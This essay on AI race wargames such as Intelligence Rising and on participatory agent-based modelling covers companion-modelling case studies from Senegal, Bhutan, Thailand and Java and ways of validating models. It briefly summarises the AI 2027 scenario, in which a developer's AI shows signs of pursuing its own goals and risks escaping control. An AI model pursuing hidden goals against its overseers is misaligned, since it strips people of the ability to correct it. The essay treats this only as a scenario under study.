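# What participatory simulation games can reveal about AI races and takeoff

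## AI race games, agent-based models and companion modelling

In an AI race game, small teams play governments and technology companies that are trying to build very powerful AI. Armed forces and think tanks have run similar games since the Cold War, mostly about wars and diplomatic crises. The AI versions are newer, and their players include researchers, students and AI company staff.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, an AI race game for four teams. Two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others.

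The moves in this example turn are invented, but they follow the game's real sequence. The teams talk first, some of them in private. The American government and an American company agree that the company will hold back its next system until it has finished safety tests. Then every team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen. The company announces the tests but secretly puts all its researchers on the next level of the tree. The Chinese government orders a secret operation to steal the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The facilitator, who leads the game, works out all the results together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power to judge how each action would turn out. The facilitator then announces the results to everyone, except for the secret parts, which only the team concerned hears. If the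 theft succeeds, the Chinese government starts the next turn with the same system as the company, and the company doesn't know.

The competition in this example is an AI race, in which companies or states try to reach more powerful AI first, often by sacrificing some safety. People dispute whether the great powers are in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also warns that the United States could lose such a race, could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or could see AI itself "win". Designers who start a game with four rivals and a technology tree have already sided with those who think there is a race.

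Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether in months or decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises a well-known fictional account, the scenario AI 2027. In it, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can improve AI, reasoning that whoever automates AI research first will leave every competitor behind. When its latest system shows signs of pursuing its own goals, the leadership must either shut it down and lose to China or carry on and risk losing control. Race and takeoff reinforce each other in that story. In a game, though, the designer decides how many levels the technology tree has and how fast a team can climb it, so the speed of takeoff is partly an input.

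Games like this are wargames, even if they involve no fighting. US military doctrine, as quoted in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, count disaster response and technology problems among the possible subjects. Wargames also vary a lot in size. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put "decision games" at the small end, where players answer questions about a prompt for an hour or two and their answers usually have no consequences. Full-scale wargames, at the other end, can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a type of discussion-based game that falls between the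 two. Tabletop exercises usually last hours, and one facilitator can often run them alone.

Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions bring about. Hogan and Brennen distinguish quantitative games, where players choose from fixed types of move and the rules determine the consequences, from qualitative ones, where players may propose anything possible in real life and a moderator decides how it turns out. In the 1950s, two divisions of RAND, the American research institute, built rival versions of a Cold War game along these lines. Mixed forms are common. In Intelligence Rising, a technology tree structures the research and the facilitator decides most of the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators have handled some matters differently, such as what happens when a state nationalises a company. Where players might distrust the facilitator's rulings, organisers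 can appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate.

### A role-playing game as an agent-based model

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall result. Suppose ten farmers draw water from one canal, in order from top to bottom. The canal carries 100 units a season and each field needs 10. Every farmer follows the same decision rule, which is to take 10 units, but to try to take 12 if they or the farmer next to them went short last season.

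In a normal season, each farmer gets 10 units. Suppose one dry season brings only 80. The first eight farmers take 10 each and the last two get nothing. The next season the canal is full again, but farmers eight, nine and ten are nervous. The first seven take 70 units between them, the eighth and ninth take 12 each, and 6 remain for the tenth. A season later the eighth farmer is calm again because both neighbours had enough, but the ninth is still nervous because the tenth went short. The ninth therefore takes 12 and the tenth gets 8, and this repeats every season. A single drought has left the last farmer permanently short on a canal that carries enough for all, though no farmer intended this and it isn't written into any rule of the model.

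In a participatory simulation, people make the decisions of some or all of the agents. In a participatory version of the canal model, ten people would decide how much water to take instead of following the rule, while the canal, the order and the amounts of water would stay the same. The player in ninth place may then strike a deal with the tenth that the modeller never thought of.

The modeller Jen Badham makes the same point with a real case. In Gnith, Senegal, crop farmers and cattle herders were in conflict over land. CIRAD, a French agricultural research organisation, ran workshops with a local partner in which villagers and other land users designed a game about the conflict. They laid a grid over a map of the area and scored each square for rice, vegetables and, month by month, cattle. Each player took an occupation other than their own, and players took turns choosing squares over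 twelve rounds, one for each month, trying to earn enough points to support a family.

Badham argues that this game "is already an agent-based model". It represents a process, land use, in which each player decides without central control. The differences between players and between plots matter, and players affect one another because a square that one of them occupies is closed to everyone else. After play, the participants explained their choices, and the researchers wrote a program that replicated the game, including how the players made decisions. The program could try out many more proposals than a group, which can play only a few versions of a game in a day.

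An AI race game has the same parts. The teams are the agents, the technology tree and the budgets are their environment, and they interact through agreements, threats and theft. But the likeness is looser than at Gnith, where the board and the points settled what each choice earned. In Intelligence Rising, much of that depends on the facilitator's own knowledge, so coding the game would require a decision rule for the facilitator as well as one for each team. Each team is also a group of two or three people, who may disagree. National security games in general have this gap. Clancy, Gawrys and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Modeling the Peace Game*, observe that few if any wargames come with a model of their own structure, and they set out to reconstruct one for a game after the fact.

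In companion modelling, researchers and stakeholders (people with a part in the real problem) build a model together, play it, discuss what was wrong with it, and revise it, usually more than once. The game and the computer program are two versions of the same model from the start, and the stakeholders can correct both. The practice began in natural resource management, and the Gnith project is an example of it. *Foundations of GAM Research* (Szczepanska, 2023) offers guidelines for research that combines games with agent-based models. Using this approach for AI race games would mean writing down assumptions that are now left to a facilitator's judgement, so that an engineer or a diplomat could object to them.

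### What a game is for

How much rigour a game needs depends on its purpose, because evidence good enough for one purpose can be worthless for another. Elizabeth Bartels, who wrote a 2020 dissertation on games for national security policy, distinguishes four purposes: exploring a system, comparing conditions, finding new options and evaluating decisions. Hogan and Brennen explain that the first two serve to understand a problem and the last two to address it, and that within each pair one belongs to early research and the other to mature research.

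Exploring a system means drawing out how experts believe a problem works and how it may develop. For example, an organiser might gather chip specialists and diplomats to play through the first year of automated AI research. This requires players who know the subject and a record of their reasons as well as their moves, because two players can make the same move while holding opposite theories. The result is a description of what the experts believe, and a single run can add to it.

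Comparing conditions is more demanding. To test whether inspections make agreements between AI powers last longer, a designer needs runs with and without inspections, comparable players in both, the same adjudication throughout, and enough repetitions to rule out luck. Clancy and colleagues note that many wargames are run rarely, maybe even once. A single run cannot provide this comparison, however good its players are.

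One run may be enough when the goal is to find new options, since a single proposal that nobody had considered counts as a success. To identify such proposals, the organisers need a record of everything proposed and a list of the options already known. Testing whether a proposal would work requires other methods. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, Bartels gives the example of an office that uses a game to pick out promising technologies and then has analysts model the best of them.

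Evaluation means judging the players' decisions against a standard. The organisers have to set that standard before play, and they need good reason to think the game's consequences resemble real ones. Otherwise the score doesn't measure how good the decisions were. For example, if a team scores well by pausing its research and the facilitator believes in pauses, the result may show only that the team and the facilitator agree.

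AI race games are best suited to exploration and weakest at evaluation, because nobody has observed a takeoff. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) draws on the modeller Steven Bankes's distinction between "consolidative" models, which assemble established knowledge into a stand-in for the real system, and exploration, a looser use of models in which the user's understanding of the problem itself can shift. A weather model can be consolidative, but the established knowledge needed for such a model of takeoff is missing, and a careful set of rules does not supply it. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels similarly advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis and focused ones tend to produce hypotheses, so testing still has to follow in either case.

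Some games serve none of these four purposes because their designers mean them to teach. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargaming. A teacher may legitimately rig a game. Bartels, writing for an Australian defence website, describes short classroom games that convey information well because students choose among a few set options in a world designed entirely by the instructor. A game meant to produce findings must allow results that its designer did not want, so problems arise when people treat a teaching game as research. If a designer builds a game to show that races are dangerous, and the races in it go badly, the game has worked as a lesson but has supplied very little evidence about races.

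Intelligence Rising fits both sides of this distinction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it primarily pedagogical, but they also hold that its open-ended actions make it useful for exploring plausible futures. That is reasonable as long as "plausible" isn't taken to mean "likely". The Hoover Institution, which keeps an archive of wargames, likewise holds that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can reveal why and how an outcome came about. Even that claim should be limited to outcomes within the game, since those are what a record of play can explain.

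### Who plays, and what to ask of the results

The players of AI games are no longer only enthusiasts. Of the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising that its facilitators reviewed, four were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or charities and two for insurers, with university and training courses making up much of the remainder. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of task.)

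Reports in October 2026 that AI companies were holding exercises of their own go back to an Axios story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi wrote that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately "gaming out" a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

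This is good evidence that company leaders take such scenarios seriously, but it does little to show that they play AI race games. Curi describes the backlash after a disaster, and much of the planning concerns how to educate members of Congress quickly. The story mentions no assigned roles, turns or adjudication. OpenAI's exercises may be full tabletop exercises or structured meetings, since the spokesperson's words fit both.

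Three questions help to settle what a run with players like these can establish. One is whether the model is sound, meaning that the rules, the roles and the facilitator's rulings resemble the world closely enough for the purpose at hand. A game can also be used to check another model. Bartels mentions a RAND team that had built a mathematical model of escalation in space and used a game to check it before paying for a program to examine thousands of cases.

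Playing a game may also change participants' beliefs. A minister who loses control of a simulated AI may come away with different views, but these may be more vivid without being better.

The last is which results come from the design. If the farmers in the canal example react only to their own shortages, not their neighbours', the drought still hurts the last two, but by the second season after it everyone has 10 units again. The permanent shortage therefore came from one small part of the decision rule. An AI race game contains dozens of such details, about how often thefts succeed, how quickly research advances and what the first team to reach the top can do to the others, and many of them exist only as a facilitator's habits.

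## Case reports: how stakeholders build and correct a model

Companion modelling is meant to reveal such habits, and most of the evidence on how well it works comes from case reports by the researchers who ran the projects.

A project starts with a question that everyone involved can accept, because the question determines what the model can leave out. Researchers and stakeholders then list the people, resources and processes relevant to it. The researchers use this list to build a first model, which they turn into a game that people can learn and play in about half a day. In a debriefing after each round, stakeholders compare the game with their own experience, and the researchers revise the model. A computer version often follows, to explore further proposals.

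At Gnith, the villagers designed the game first and the program followed, while in the Senegal River case below the program came first. *Companion Modelling* (Étienne, 2014), a book by practitioners of the method, describes a three-day workshop in Senegal. The participants wrote down the resources and each user's rules on the first day, played the game on the second, and used a computer version to discuss possible solutions on the third. D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003), who worked on that project, note that the purpose of the models also changes during the process, from reaching a first agreement about the situation to testing regulations and then ways of enforcing them.

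### The charter

*Our Companion Modelling Approach* (Barreteau, 2003) sets out the practitioners' shared commitments in a charter signed by Barreteau and eleven others. Above all, they agree to expose every assumption behind a model to refutation each time they return to the field. They also agree to look for assumptions they have made without noticing, and to consider from the start how a project will affect the people in it. They promise particular care over validation because, in their view, no general theory of model validation exists.

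The charter's signatories treat scientific knowledge as one point of view among several. If a hydrologist and a farmer disagree about who gets water in a dry month, the hydrologist doesn't win just by being a scientist. Commentators mainly discussed this point when the charter appeared in a French journal.

A farmer can refute the assumption that farmers always repay the bank first by describing a season in which nobody did, but has no special authority on how fast an aquifer refills. Even if all the participants accept an assumption, it may be false. The charter partly allows for this by separating two uses of the method, producing knowledge about a system and supporting a collective decision. In the second, the signatories want to improve how people decide and do not claim to find the best solution. A model can help neighbours negotiate even if some of its assumptions would not stand up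 to scientific testing.

The charter also discourages attachment to any one model, and practitioners sometimes call their models "disposable". After each round in the field, the researchers may adapt the last model or build a new one, so a long project produces a family of models.

### Deciding what belongs in the model

ARDI, short for actors, resources, dynamics and interactions, is a procedure for building the first model with stakeholders. *ARDI* (Etienne, Du Toit and Pollard, 2011) illustrates it with workshops on what drives changes in the flow of the Crocodile River in South Africa. Gwapedza, Barreteau and colleagues (2024) later combined the procedure with an agent-based model in work with South African water users.

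Participants take turns giving one answer at a time, and a facilitator puts each answer on a board that everyone can see. This gives each person a chance to speak and delays debate until there are answers to discuss. A second person notes who supports whom and why people change their minds.

Participants first list the actors: the people who use or directly affect the resource, and those who influence them from further away, such as regulators and funders. This can involve a modelling decision. For example, a herd of cattle is an actor if it chooses where to graze, but a resource if the shepherd chooses. Participants then list the resources, each with the indicator people would check before making a decision about it. For the dynamics, they list the processes that drive change. If there are too many, each person ranks ten, and the group keeps the five with the highest total scores.

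The interactions take longest, from half a day for a simple diagram to a full day for one with up to eight actors. Participants draw arrows between actors and resources and label each with a verb. The facilitator asks them to replace empty phrases such as "the farmer farms the field". Whoever proposes an arrow also says, if they know, what information the actor relies on. For example, a farmer uses less irrigation water when the level in the dam falls below three metres. This is already a decision rule, and a programmer would only need to ask how much less water the farmer uses to code it.

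The Crocodile River diagrams show the group's corrections. Red marks later additions, strikethrough marks deletions, and italics mark terms the facilitator suggested to end a deadlock. When the group discussed who takes water from the river, it removed rural communities from the list of important actors because they took so little. It added developers and urban residents when it discussed pollution. The group split foresters into two classes by how well they complied with the water law, and later reconsidered. The facilitator suggested the term "life support" for the link between surface water and the area's plants and animals, and the group accepted it after much discussion.

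With a record like this, an outsider can tell which parts of a model came from the participants and which from the facilitator, and can question the group's choices. For example, leaving out rural communities is reasonable if the only question is what changes the river's flow. But a model without them can't show how a change in flow would affect them, so nobody should use it to decide how to share the water.

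### Irrigation in the Senegal River valley

*Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems* (Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty, 2001) gives one of the fullest accounts of stakeholders testing a model. Irrigation schemes in the Senegal River valley, all less than thirty years old, were producing disappointing results, and the researchers suspected that farmers' difficulties in coordinating were partly to blame. To explore this, they built SHADOC, an agent-based model of a typical scheme in the valley.

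In the model, a pumping station feeds a main canal, which supplies five watercourses with plots along them. Farmers can open or close their plots to the water, and each open plot receives twice as much as the next open one downstream. If 42 units of water reach a watercourse with three open plots, the plots get 24, 12 and 6 units. If the first plot is closed, the other two get 28 and 14.

Each simulated farmer belongs to three groups, which deal with the watercourse, credit and the pump. Farmers also have a social status, friends with whom they exchange help and information, and a goal that determines how much effort and money they put into the plot. At the start of a season, farmers look for credit. Those who can start the season ask the pumping group for water, then sow, irrigate, harvest and, if able and willing, repay their loans. At the end, every agent judges how the season went, and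 a dissatisfied agent copies all the rules of another that seems to have done well.

Playing SHADOC as it stood would have required about sixty people to make similar choices more than a hundred times, so the team reduced it to a game for ten to fifteen players, with two watercourses and about eight turns in a season. Each player drew three cards at random, which set their social status, production goal and attitude to repaying loans. The board with the plots stood out of sight of the tables that served as villages, because real fields can be several kilometres from home. On each turn, another card determined whether the player was free to visit the field. Some players also managed the pump, the credit or a watercourse for the others. The team then wrote a smaller program with the same rules as the game.

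The first people to play were members of a federation of village associations, who persuaded the team to drop a few rules they considered unimportant. The team then ran half-day sessions in the schemes it had studied. Farmers there found the picture satisfactory, and some were anxious for the researchers to clean the board before leaving so that people from other villages couldn't see how they had behaved. The sessions tested whether farmers recognised the model's assumptions, but couldn't test its behaviour over time because no session got past the second season.

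In October 1999 the team therefore held a three-day workshop with three observers and ten players from across the valley, including farmers, agricultural advisers and managers of irrigation associations. These players were more critical. They objected most to the weight the game gave to social status, and they refused to accept that caste played any part in irrigation. But they acknowledged that other hierarchies influenced who lent money to whom and who worked for whom, as the game had assumed caste did. So the researchers replaced castes with a general relation of higher and lower rank, which a facilitator could illustrate with whatever example suited the players.

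The two local observers doubted that the objection was sincere. They thought it was awkward for the players to say that caste mattered, because the players had never met before, a presidential election was approaching, and castes officially no longer existed. The observers may be right, but this kind of explanation is dangerous for a method built on refutation, because researchers who can attribute an objection to politeness can keep any assumption they like. The revision had a similar weakness, since a general relation of rank is harder to reject than caste and may leave the model working as before.

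Daré and Barreteau (2003), in *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation*, provide a better test. They recorded the game in Wuro-Madiu, one of the villages where the team had developed the model, and compared it with interviews about a real dispute over loans. In the debriefing, the farmers said how well each part of the game matched their lives.

| Part of the game | Farmers' verdict | What happens in the village |
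|---|---|---|
| Production goals | Accepted | Farmers do differ in how much they invest, though less clearly than on the cards |
| Attitudes to repayment | Partly accepted | Repayment depends on pests and water shortages, and on whether the creditor is a neighbour or a business in the city |
| Social statuses | Accepted, except the highest | The village has such a hierarchy, but the players did not see the top rank as a status |
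| Effects of status on farm work | Rejected | People of high status may help low-status friends on their plots |
| Division of water | Rejected | Farmers partly plug pipes with clay, which can favour downstream plots |

The players joked openly about rank. When a high-status man drew a low-status card, he pretended to be angry, and the others made fun of him, including a player who really had that status. But they still denied that status governed work in the fields. This suggests that the 1999 objection had some substance and that the observers were too quick to explain it away.

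The clay plugs may matter even more for the model's results. A rule that halves the water at each open plot guarantees that the last farmers on a watercourse get the least. If real farmers can offset this with a handful of clay, a downstream shortage in the simulation comes at least partly from the rule. A short conversation with the farmers revealed this problem, which more runs of SHADOC could not have done.

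Players in the Wuro-Madiu session also brought much of their real lives into the game. They abandoned the water rule they had agreed on whenever a sown plot was in danger, and explained that they do the same at home. In the second season, a player who wanted the rule applied strictly quarrelled with the head of his farmers' organisation, and the game had to stop. The players set up a committee and called in a mediator, the same man who had helped settle the real dispute over loans. This makes the game a good way to study Wuro-Madiu. But another village, without that mediator, might have reached a different outcome under the same rules, so a single session is weak evidence about irrigation schemes in general.

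Barreteau and colleagues claim only modest practical results. The 1999 players gave the game and the program a local name meaning roughly "the irrigator's overnight bag", and several asked to take the game home to support discussions in their villages. After playing, they were comfortable choosing scenarios for the computer and discussing the results. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet really used the tools to support a discussion about managing a scheme. They also say that players preferred to be hard-working farmers who pay their debts, so the less flattering scenarios were poorly explored.

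### What happened to two agreements

A project in Lingmuteychu, a catchment in Bhutan with seven villages, did lead to a decision. *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan* explains that traditional rules let upstream villages such as Limbukha control the release of water for rice to the villages below, and this control had caused conflict for generations. According to *Companion modeling, conflict resolution, and institution building*, the villagers played a game and confirmed that its setting, rules and results made sense. The researchers turned the game into a program to explore different scenarios, and the villages reached a concrete agreement on sharing water. The team then built a second model to help the villages create an institution to manage the whole catchment.

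This is a success by the method's own standards. But according to Étienne's book, by easing the conflict between two upstream villages, the new committee fuelled a similar one between two communities further downstream. An evaluator who asked only the first two villages would have missed the second conflict.

A project on Tarawa, a Pacific atoll in Kiribati, disappointed its designers. Landowners were in conflict with the public works authorities. The researchers mapped each side's beliefs, put the shared ones into the computer model, and turned the conflicting ones into events that the game master could trigger. These events started from a "paradise island" and grew steadily more tense. A member of the team, commenting on Badham's article about Gnith, recalled that the modelling and gaming "worked beyond expectation". The participants drew up a charter for managing the resource, but nobody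 put it into practice. The team member blamed vested interests and the lack of a way to hold participants to their commitments after the game.

Étienne's book adds that some players dominated the discussions and held to their original positions until the end. More powerful officials, whom the researchers had not invited, later imposed their own decisions and adopted none of the workshop's proposals. With hindsight, it might have been better to invite them, but one of the designers doubted that a few more weeks of research beforehand would have revealed who they were and what they would do. The failure had little to do with the quality of the model, because even a group that builds a sound model and agrees on what follows from it can lack the power to act.

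Reports like these are good evidence that something can happen. The farmers of Wuro-Madiu found a faulty water rule, and one such case is enough to show that non-programmers can correct an agent-based model. The reports also show how a correction came about, because the people who ran the sessions know which remark led to which change. They are much weaker evidence that the method caused the outcome. Villages in Lingmuteychu might have reached an agreement through ordinary mediation, and there was no similar catchment without a game to compare them with. Separate studies are needed to check simulated seasons statistically against played ones, or to measure participants' views before and after.

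Case reports are also weak evidence of how often projects succeed, because researchers choose which projects to write up and have reasons to prefer the ones that went well. The Tarawa team member called the Gnith project "probably a once-off" in its richness and success, which is a reason not to treat it as typical. The practitioners have tried to correct for this by describing 27 of their cases in a standard format and assessing 18 of them by questioning both participants and designers. But members of the same network organised that exercise too.

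Admissions that go against the researchers' own interests therefore deserve extra weight. The Senegal team's account of the faults in its model is easier to believe because the team also admits that the tools had not yet changed anything. By contrast, the Bhutan programme's own "outcome story", *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*, lists greater trust and better communication among its highlights, which are results that funders would want to see.

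### When powerful participants steer the model

Letting participants challenge every assumption helps only if they dare to do so. Barnaud and Van Paassen argue in *Equity, Power Games, and Legitimacy* (2013) that designers of participatory projects face a dilemma. If they stay neutral, the most powerful participants can dominate the process, and the project may deepen existing inequality. If they help the weaker side, others can fairly question their right to interfere.

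Their own case comes from Nan province in northern Thailand, where a new national park was about to restrict two villages' access to the forest. More than a third of the villagers depended heavily on wild forest products for food and income. The village leaders did not, and one told the researchers that nobody collected them any more. A model based only on what the leaders said would have left out what mattered most to the poorest households.

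This can easily happen even when the poor are in the room. In one small group, two poor women said that gathering forest products for food was more important than gathering them for sale. In the full meeting immediately afterwards, they said the opposite. They later explained in private that the village leader had asked them to. A facilitator who had heard only the full meeting would have recorded the leader's opinion as theirs.

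Barnaud, who led the project, did not try to be neutral. The team first spent four months on interviews to find out who depended on what and who influenced whom. It insisted on inviting poor farmers, whom the leaders thought it pointless to include. The villagers then met without the park officers to work out their own differences before negotiating, and the officers had their own workshops. The game gave richer and poorer households visibly different interests. The team also worked hard to persuade the head of the park to take part, since he could enforce the law if talks failed. A leading AI company could similarly walk away from talks about a race.

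When the two sides finally met, they got stuck on where the park boundary should run. The researchers asked them to imagine a shared forest with no boundary, and used a computer model of fifteen households to compare three sets of rules for using the forest. They deliberately showed the effects on incomes and the forest without dwelling on maps. The participants ended by signing a memorandum that recognised common interests, such as preventing forest fires. It was only symbolic, but they considered it an important achievement. In interviews, the team also found that village leaders had become more aware of how much the poorest families needed the forest.

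These measures probably gave the poorer villagers a better hearing, but they also made the result depend more on the researchers' judgement. The importance of forest products came up in play partly because the team had designed the game to bring it up. That design is defensible as a correction for the leaders' influence, but it means the game isn't independent evidence of what the villagers would have chosen to discuss.

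Another Thai project described in Étienne's book used a similar remedy. Hmong farmers could not express themselves in joint meetings, so the researchers held separate Hmong and Thai workshops before bringing everyone together again. On the Drôme in southern France, agricultural advisers saw a game as a way to convince farmers to manage water together. The designers had not validated the model for that purpose, and they did not continue, partly because of the risk of manipulation.

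Practitioners disagree about how far to intervene on behalf of weaker participants. A chapter in the same book reports a test in which twenty practitioners chose the stance closest to their own. Seven would deliberately strengthen the weaker participants. Four preferred to stay neutral but would stop a project that threatened to harm those participants, and five placed themselves between these two positions. Only three chose stricter neutrality or no intervention at all, and one fitted none of these descriptions. The test records how practitioners see themselves, not what they do in a workshop, and only those with the time and interest took it.

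Helping the weaker side also makes it harder to keep the charter's promise to make assumptions explicit. Barnaud and Van Paassen admit that the team never used the word "power" with the villagers, and that it told the head of the park about the benefits of calming the conflict while playing down its wish to empower the villagers. They think this kind of diplomacy is close to deceiving participants for strategic reasons. The researchers kept a logbook of the assumptions behind each step to track their own choices. A few families preferred to threaten the park with violence and forest fires and refused to meet the team, so the modelling went ahead without anyone who could object on their behalf.

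## Validation studies: checking models against play

Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use. Farmers in the Senegal River valley helped validate a model when they told researchers that it divided water wrongly. Asking the people a model depicts is one of at least four tests, and a model can pass some of them and fail others.

A model of the canal with ten farmers can be tested in four ways. In a recognition test, the modeller shows the farmers the canal, the amounts of water and the decision rule, and they say what is wrong. In a rule test, the modeller watches farmers decide, in the field or in a game, and checks whether those who went short of water try to take 12 units instead of 10. A result test compares an overall pattern, such as the tenth farmer's share each season, with measurements. A prediction test uses seasons or canals not used to build the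 model, and the modeller must write down the expected result before looking.

People may recognise a rule they do not follow. Guyot and Honiden (2006), in *Agent-Based Participatory Simulations*, report that stakeholders often refuse to admit how they behave when a lot is at stake. They also cite experiments in which computer science students had to program their own strategies. The students wrote something closer to theory or an ideal than to what they had done, even if their actual strategies worked better.

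Correct rules don't guarantee correct results either. Even if every farmer behaves as the model assumes, its results can be wrong because it doesn't account for a leaking canal. A model that reproduces past results may still predict badly, because a modeller who has the measurements can keep adjusting the model until it fits. Only data the modeller has not seen can rule this out.

### When different rules give the same totals

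A model that matches the overall results may also still be wrong about how players make decisions. Suppose ten players have 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common fund. In one group, everyone gives 5. In another, five players give everything and five give nothing. Both funds contain 50 tokens, so a modeller who knows only the total can't tell the groups apart. But if the organisers now require everyone to give at least 5, nothing changes in the first group, while the second group's fund rises to 75. Two models that fit past results equally well can therefore predict different effects from a new policy, and predicting those effects is usually why people want a model.

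This problem arises in practice. Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, used data from almost a hundred such games with over 150 players. A model with only three parameters predicted average contributions extremely well. They call predicting the average the standard test, but it can't distinguish my two invented groups, which have the same average.

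*Comparing agent-based models on experimental data of irrigation games* (Baggio and Janssen, 2013) tested seven models against the decisions of 80 people in 16 groups. Some models had no parameters and made every agent random, selfish or altruistic. Others included learning and concern for other players. According to the study's entry in the Computational Model Library, a simple mix of random, selfish and altruistic agents did not perform much worse than the best models. *Using Agent-Based Models to Compare Behavioral Theories on Experimental Data* (Janssen and Baggio, 2017) repeated the exercise with 44 groups to see which theory best explained the effects of communication, and again no theory clearly beat the others.

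Sometimes the choice of rules matters little. *Where does theory have it right* compares two models of consumers switching to organic food, one with rules from theory and one with rules from a survey. The two models were equally accurate in predicting the switch, and their estimates of the effects of taxes and information campaigns differed by only about 5%. But the study limits this finding to incremental changes in behaviour, so it may not apply to the more abrupt changes of a takeoff.

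### Dairy farming in West Java

*Eliciting agents' behaviour and model validation using role playing game* (Utomo, Onggo and colleagues, 2021) applies three of the four tests to a model of dairy farming in Pangalengan, Indonesia, where most farmers own only enough land for a cattle pen and fetch forage from outside the village. The model estimates the numbers of cattle and cows and the amount of milk. Its original decision rules came from earlier research and expert opinion.

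The researchers turned the model into a board game and matched it to local conditions, because they expected people to behave more realistically in familiar situations. Each of the 48 squares stood for an area 2.5 kilometres across. Players rolled a twelve-sided die to see how far they could travel, since a farmer can cover up to 30 kilometres a day. Each button stood for enough forage to feed one cow for a year, and prices, births and household expenses followed survey data. Everyone started with four cows and two vehicles, however rich they were in real life.

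To choose the players, the team surveyed 153 farmers in 19 villages and sorted them statistically into three groups. Three farmers had large farms, 20 were experienced but had small farms, and the rest were less experienced and also had small farms. The 24 players were three, five and sixteen people from these groups, respectively. Owners of large farms were overrepresented, making up an eighth of the players but only 2% of the sample.

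Four people played in each of six sessions, for ten rounds or one hour. The sessions differed in the amount of forage on the board (24, 36 or 48 buttons) and in the risk that an unfed cow would die (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Afterwards, the researchers compared their notes with video recordings and the players' explanations, and kept 151 decisions after discarding those where these sources conflicted.

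The original model assumed that farmers sell cows when they run short of forage. To test this, the team used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no choice depends on the circumstances. Forage had no significant effect, so they kept only the risk of death, M:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 7.953 × M − 1.109

P is the probability of selling. At a 30% risk of death the equation gives 78%, and at 50% it gives 95%. The players explained that they keep a cow through a forage shortage as long as the vet considers it healthy. Their explanation matters because the statistics alone are weak evidence. The 151 decisions came from only 24 people, and four of the six sessions had the same amount of forage, so the regression could easily have missed a modest effect of forage.

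The researchers counted how often players followed the other rules. Players bought cows when they had both money and spare forage in 86% of cases, as the model assumed. But they went to the square with the most forage in only 45% of cases, and to the nearest square with enough to fill their vehicles in 52%. They stayed close partly because of the distance and partly because collecting forage near other people's homes is disrespectful and can start a conflict.

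In 83% of sales, players sold the cow with the shortest productive life left, again as the model assumed. The researchers set the other sales aside because players had made them near the end of the game in order to win. They may be right, but if players made those sales to win, they may have made some of the decisions the researchers kept for the same reason.

They then replaced one rule at a time and compared the results with real figures for 2011 and 2012. The table gives the average errors (the real figure minus the simulated one). "Pass" means a statistical test found no significant difference between the two.

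| Version of the model | Cattle | Cows | Litres of milk a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1,673 (pass) | 898 (pass) | −8,475 (fail) |
| New forage rule | 6,975 (fail) | 5,533 (fail) | 12,726 (pass) |
| New selling rule | 1,715 (pass) | 1,102 (pass) | 6,011 (pass) |
| New buying rule | 1,717 (pass) | 934 (pass) | −8,356 (fail) |

Only the new selling rule made the model pass the test on all three results, and the improvement was small. The error for milk fell from roughly 6% to 4% of real production, which was about 138,000 litres a day, while the errors for cattle and cows grew slightly. Erratic models also pass the test more easily. The original model failed on milk, but the version with the new forage rule passed with an error 50% larger because its errors varied more than twice as much.

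The forage rule is the most instructive case because it described the players better than the old rule but made the estimates of cattle and cows much worse. Utomo and colleagues attribute this to the board, on which players could see the forage on every square, as real farmers can't. They think this made the simulated farmers too efficient, so the model overestimated all three figures. But by their own formula, positive errors mean underestimates, and if so, too much efficiency doesn't explain them.

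The players thought the game captured 70–80% of their real experience, so the study also tests whether players recognize that experience in the game. It does not test prediction, because the figures for 2011 and 2012 already existed.

### An explosion that never happened

The agent-based model by Amakama, Duserre and colleagues represents the response to a hypothetical explosion at an oil and gas site. They had no figures from a real disaster to compare it with, so they used a tabletop game instead. Ten people played the final version in March 2024, in one team of doctors and one of master's students. The researchers wanted to know whether ambulances should always go to the regional hospital or a mobile field hospital should share the work.

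The field hospital was the better policy in both the model and the game. It reduced average deaths by 15% in the model, from 23.2 to 19.8 out of about 39 patients, and by 32% in the game, from 8.9 to 6.1. The model produced around three times as many deaths as the game.

Amakama and colleagues point out that they had only 18 runs of the game, against 720 of the model, and that the players' knowledge may have led to unusually good decisions. They suggest treating the game as a best case. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the researchers estimated deaths in the game from a table based on how fast a team decided. A decision within two minutes meant at most five deaths, and one that took over four minutes meant ten or more. The gap between the game and the model may therefore come from this table rather than from how people behave.

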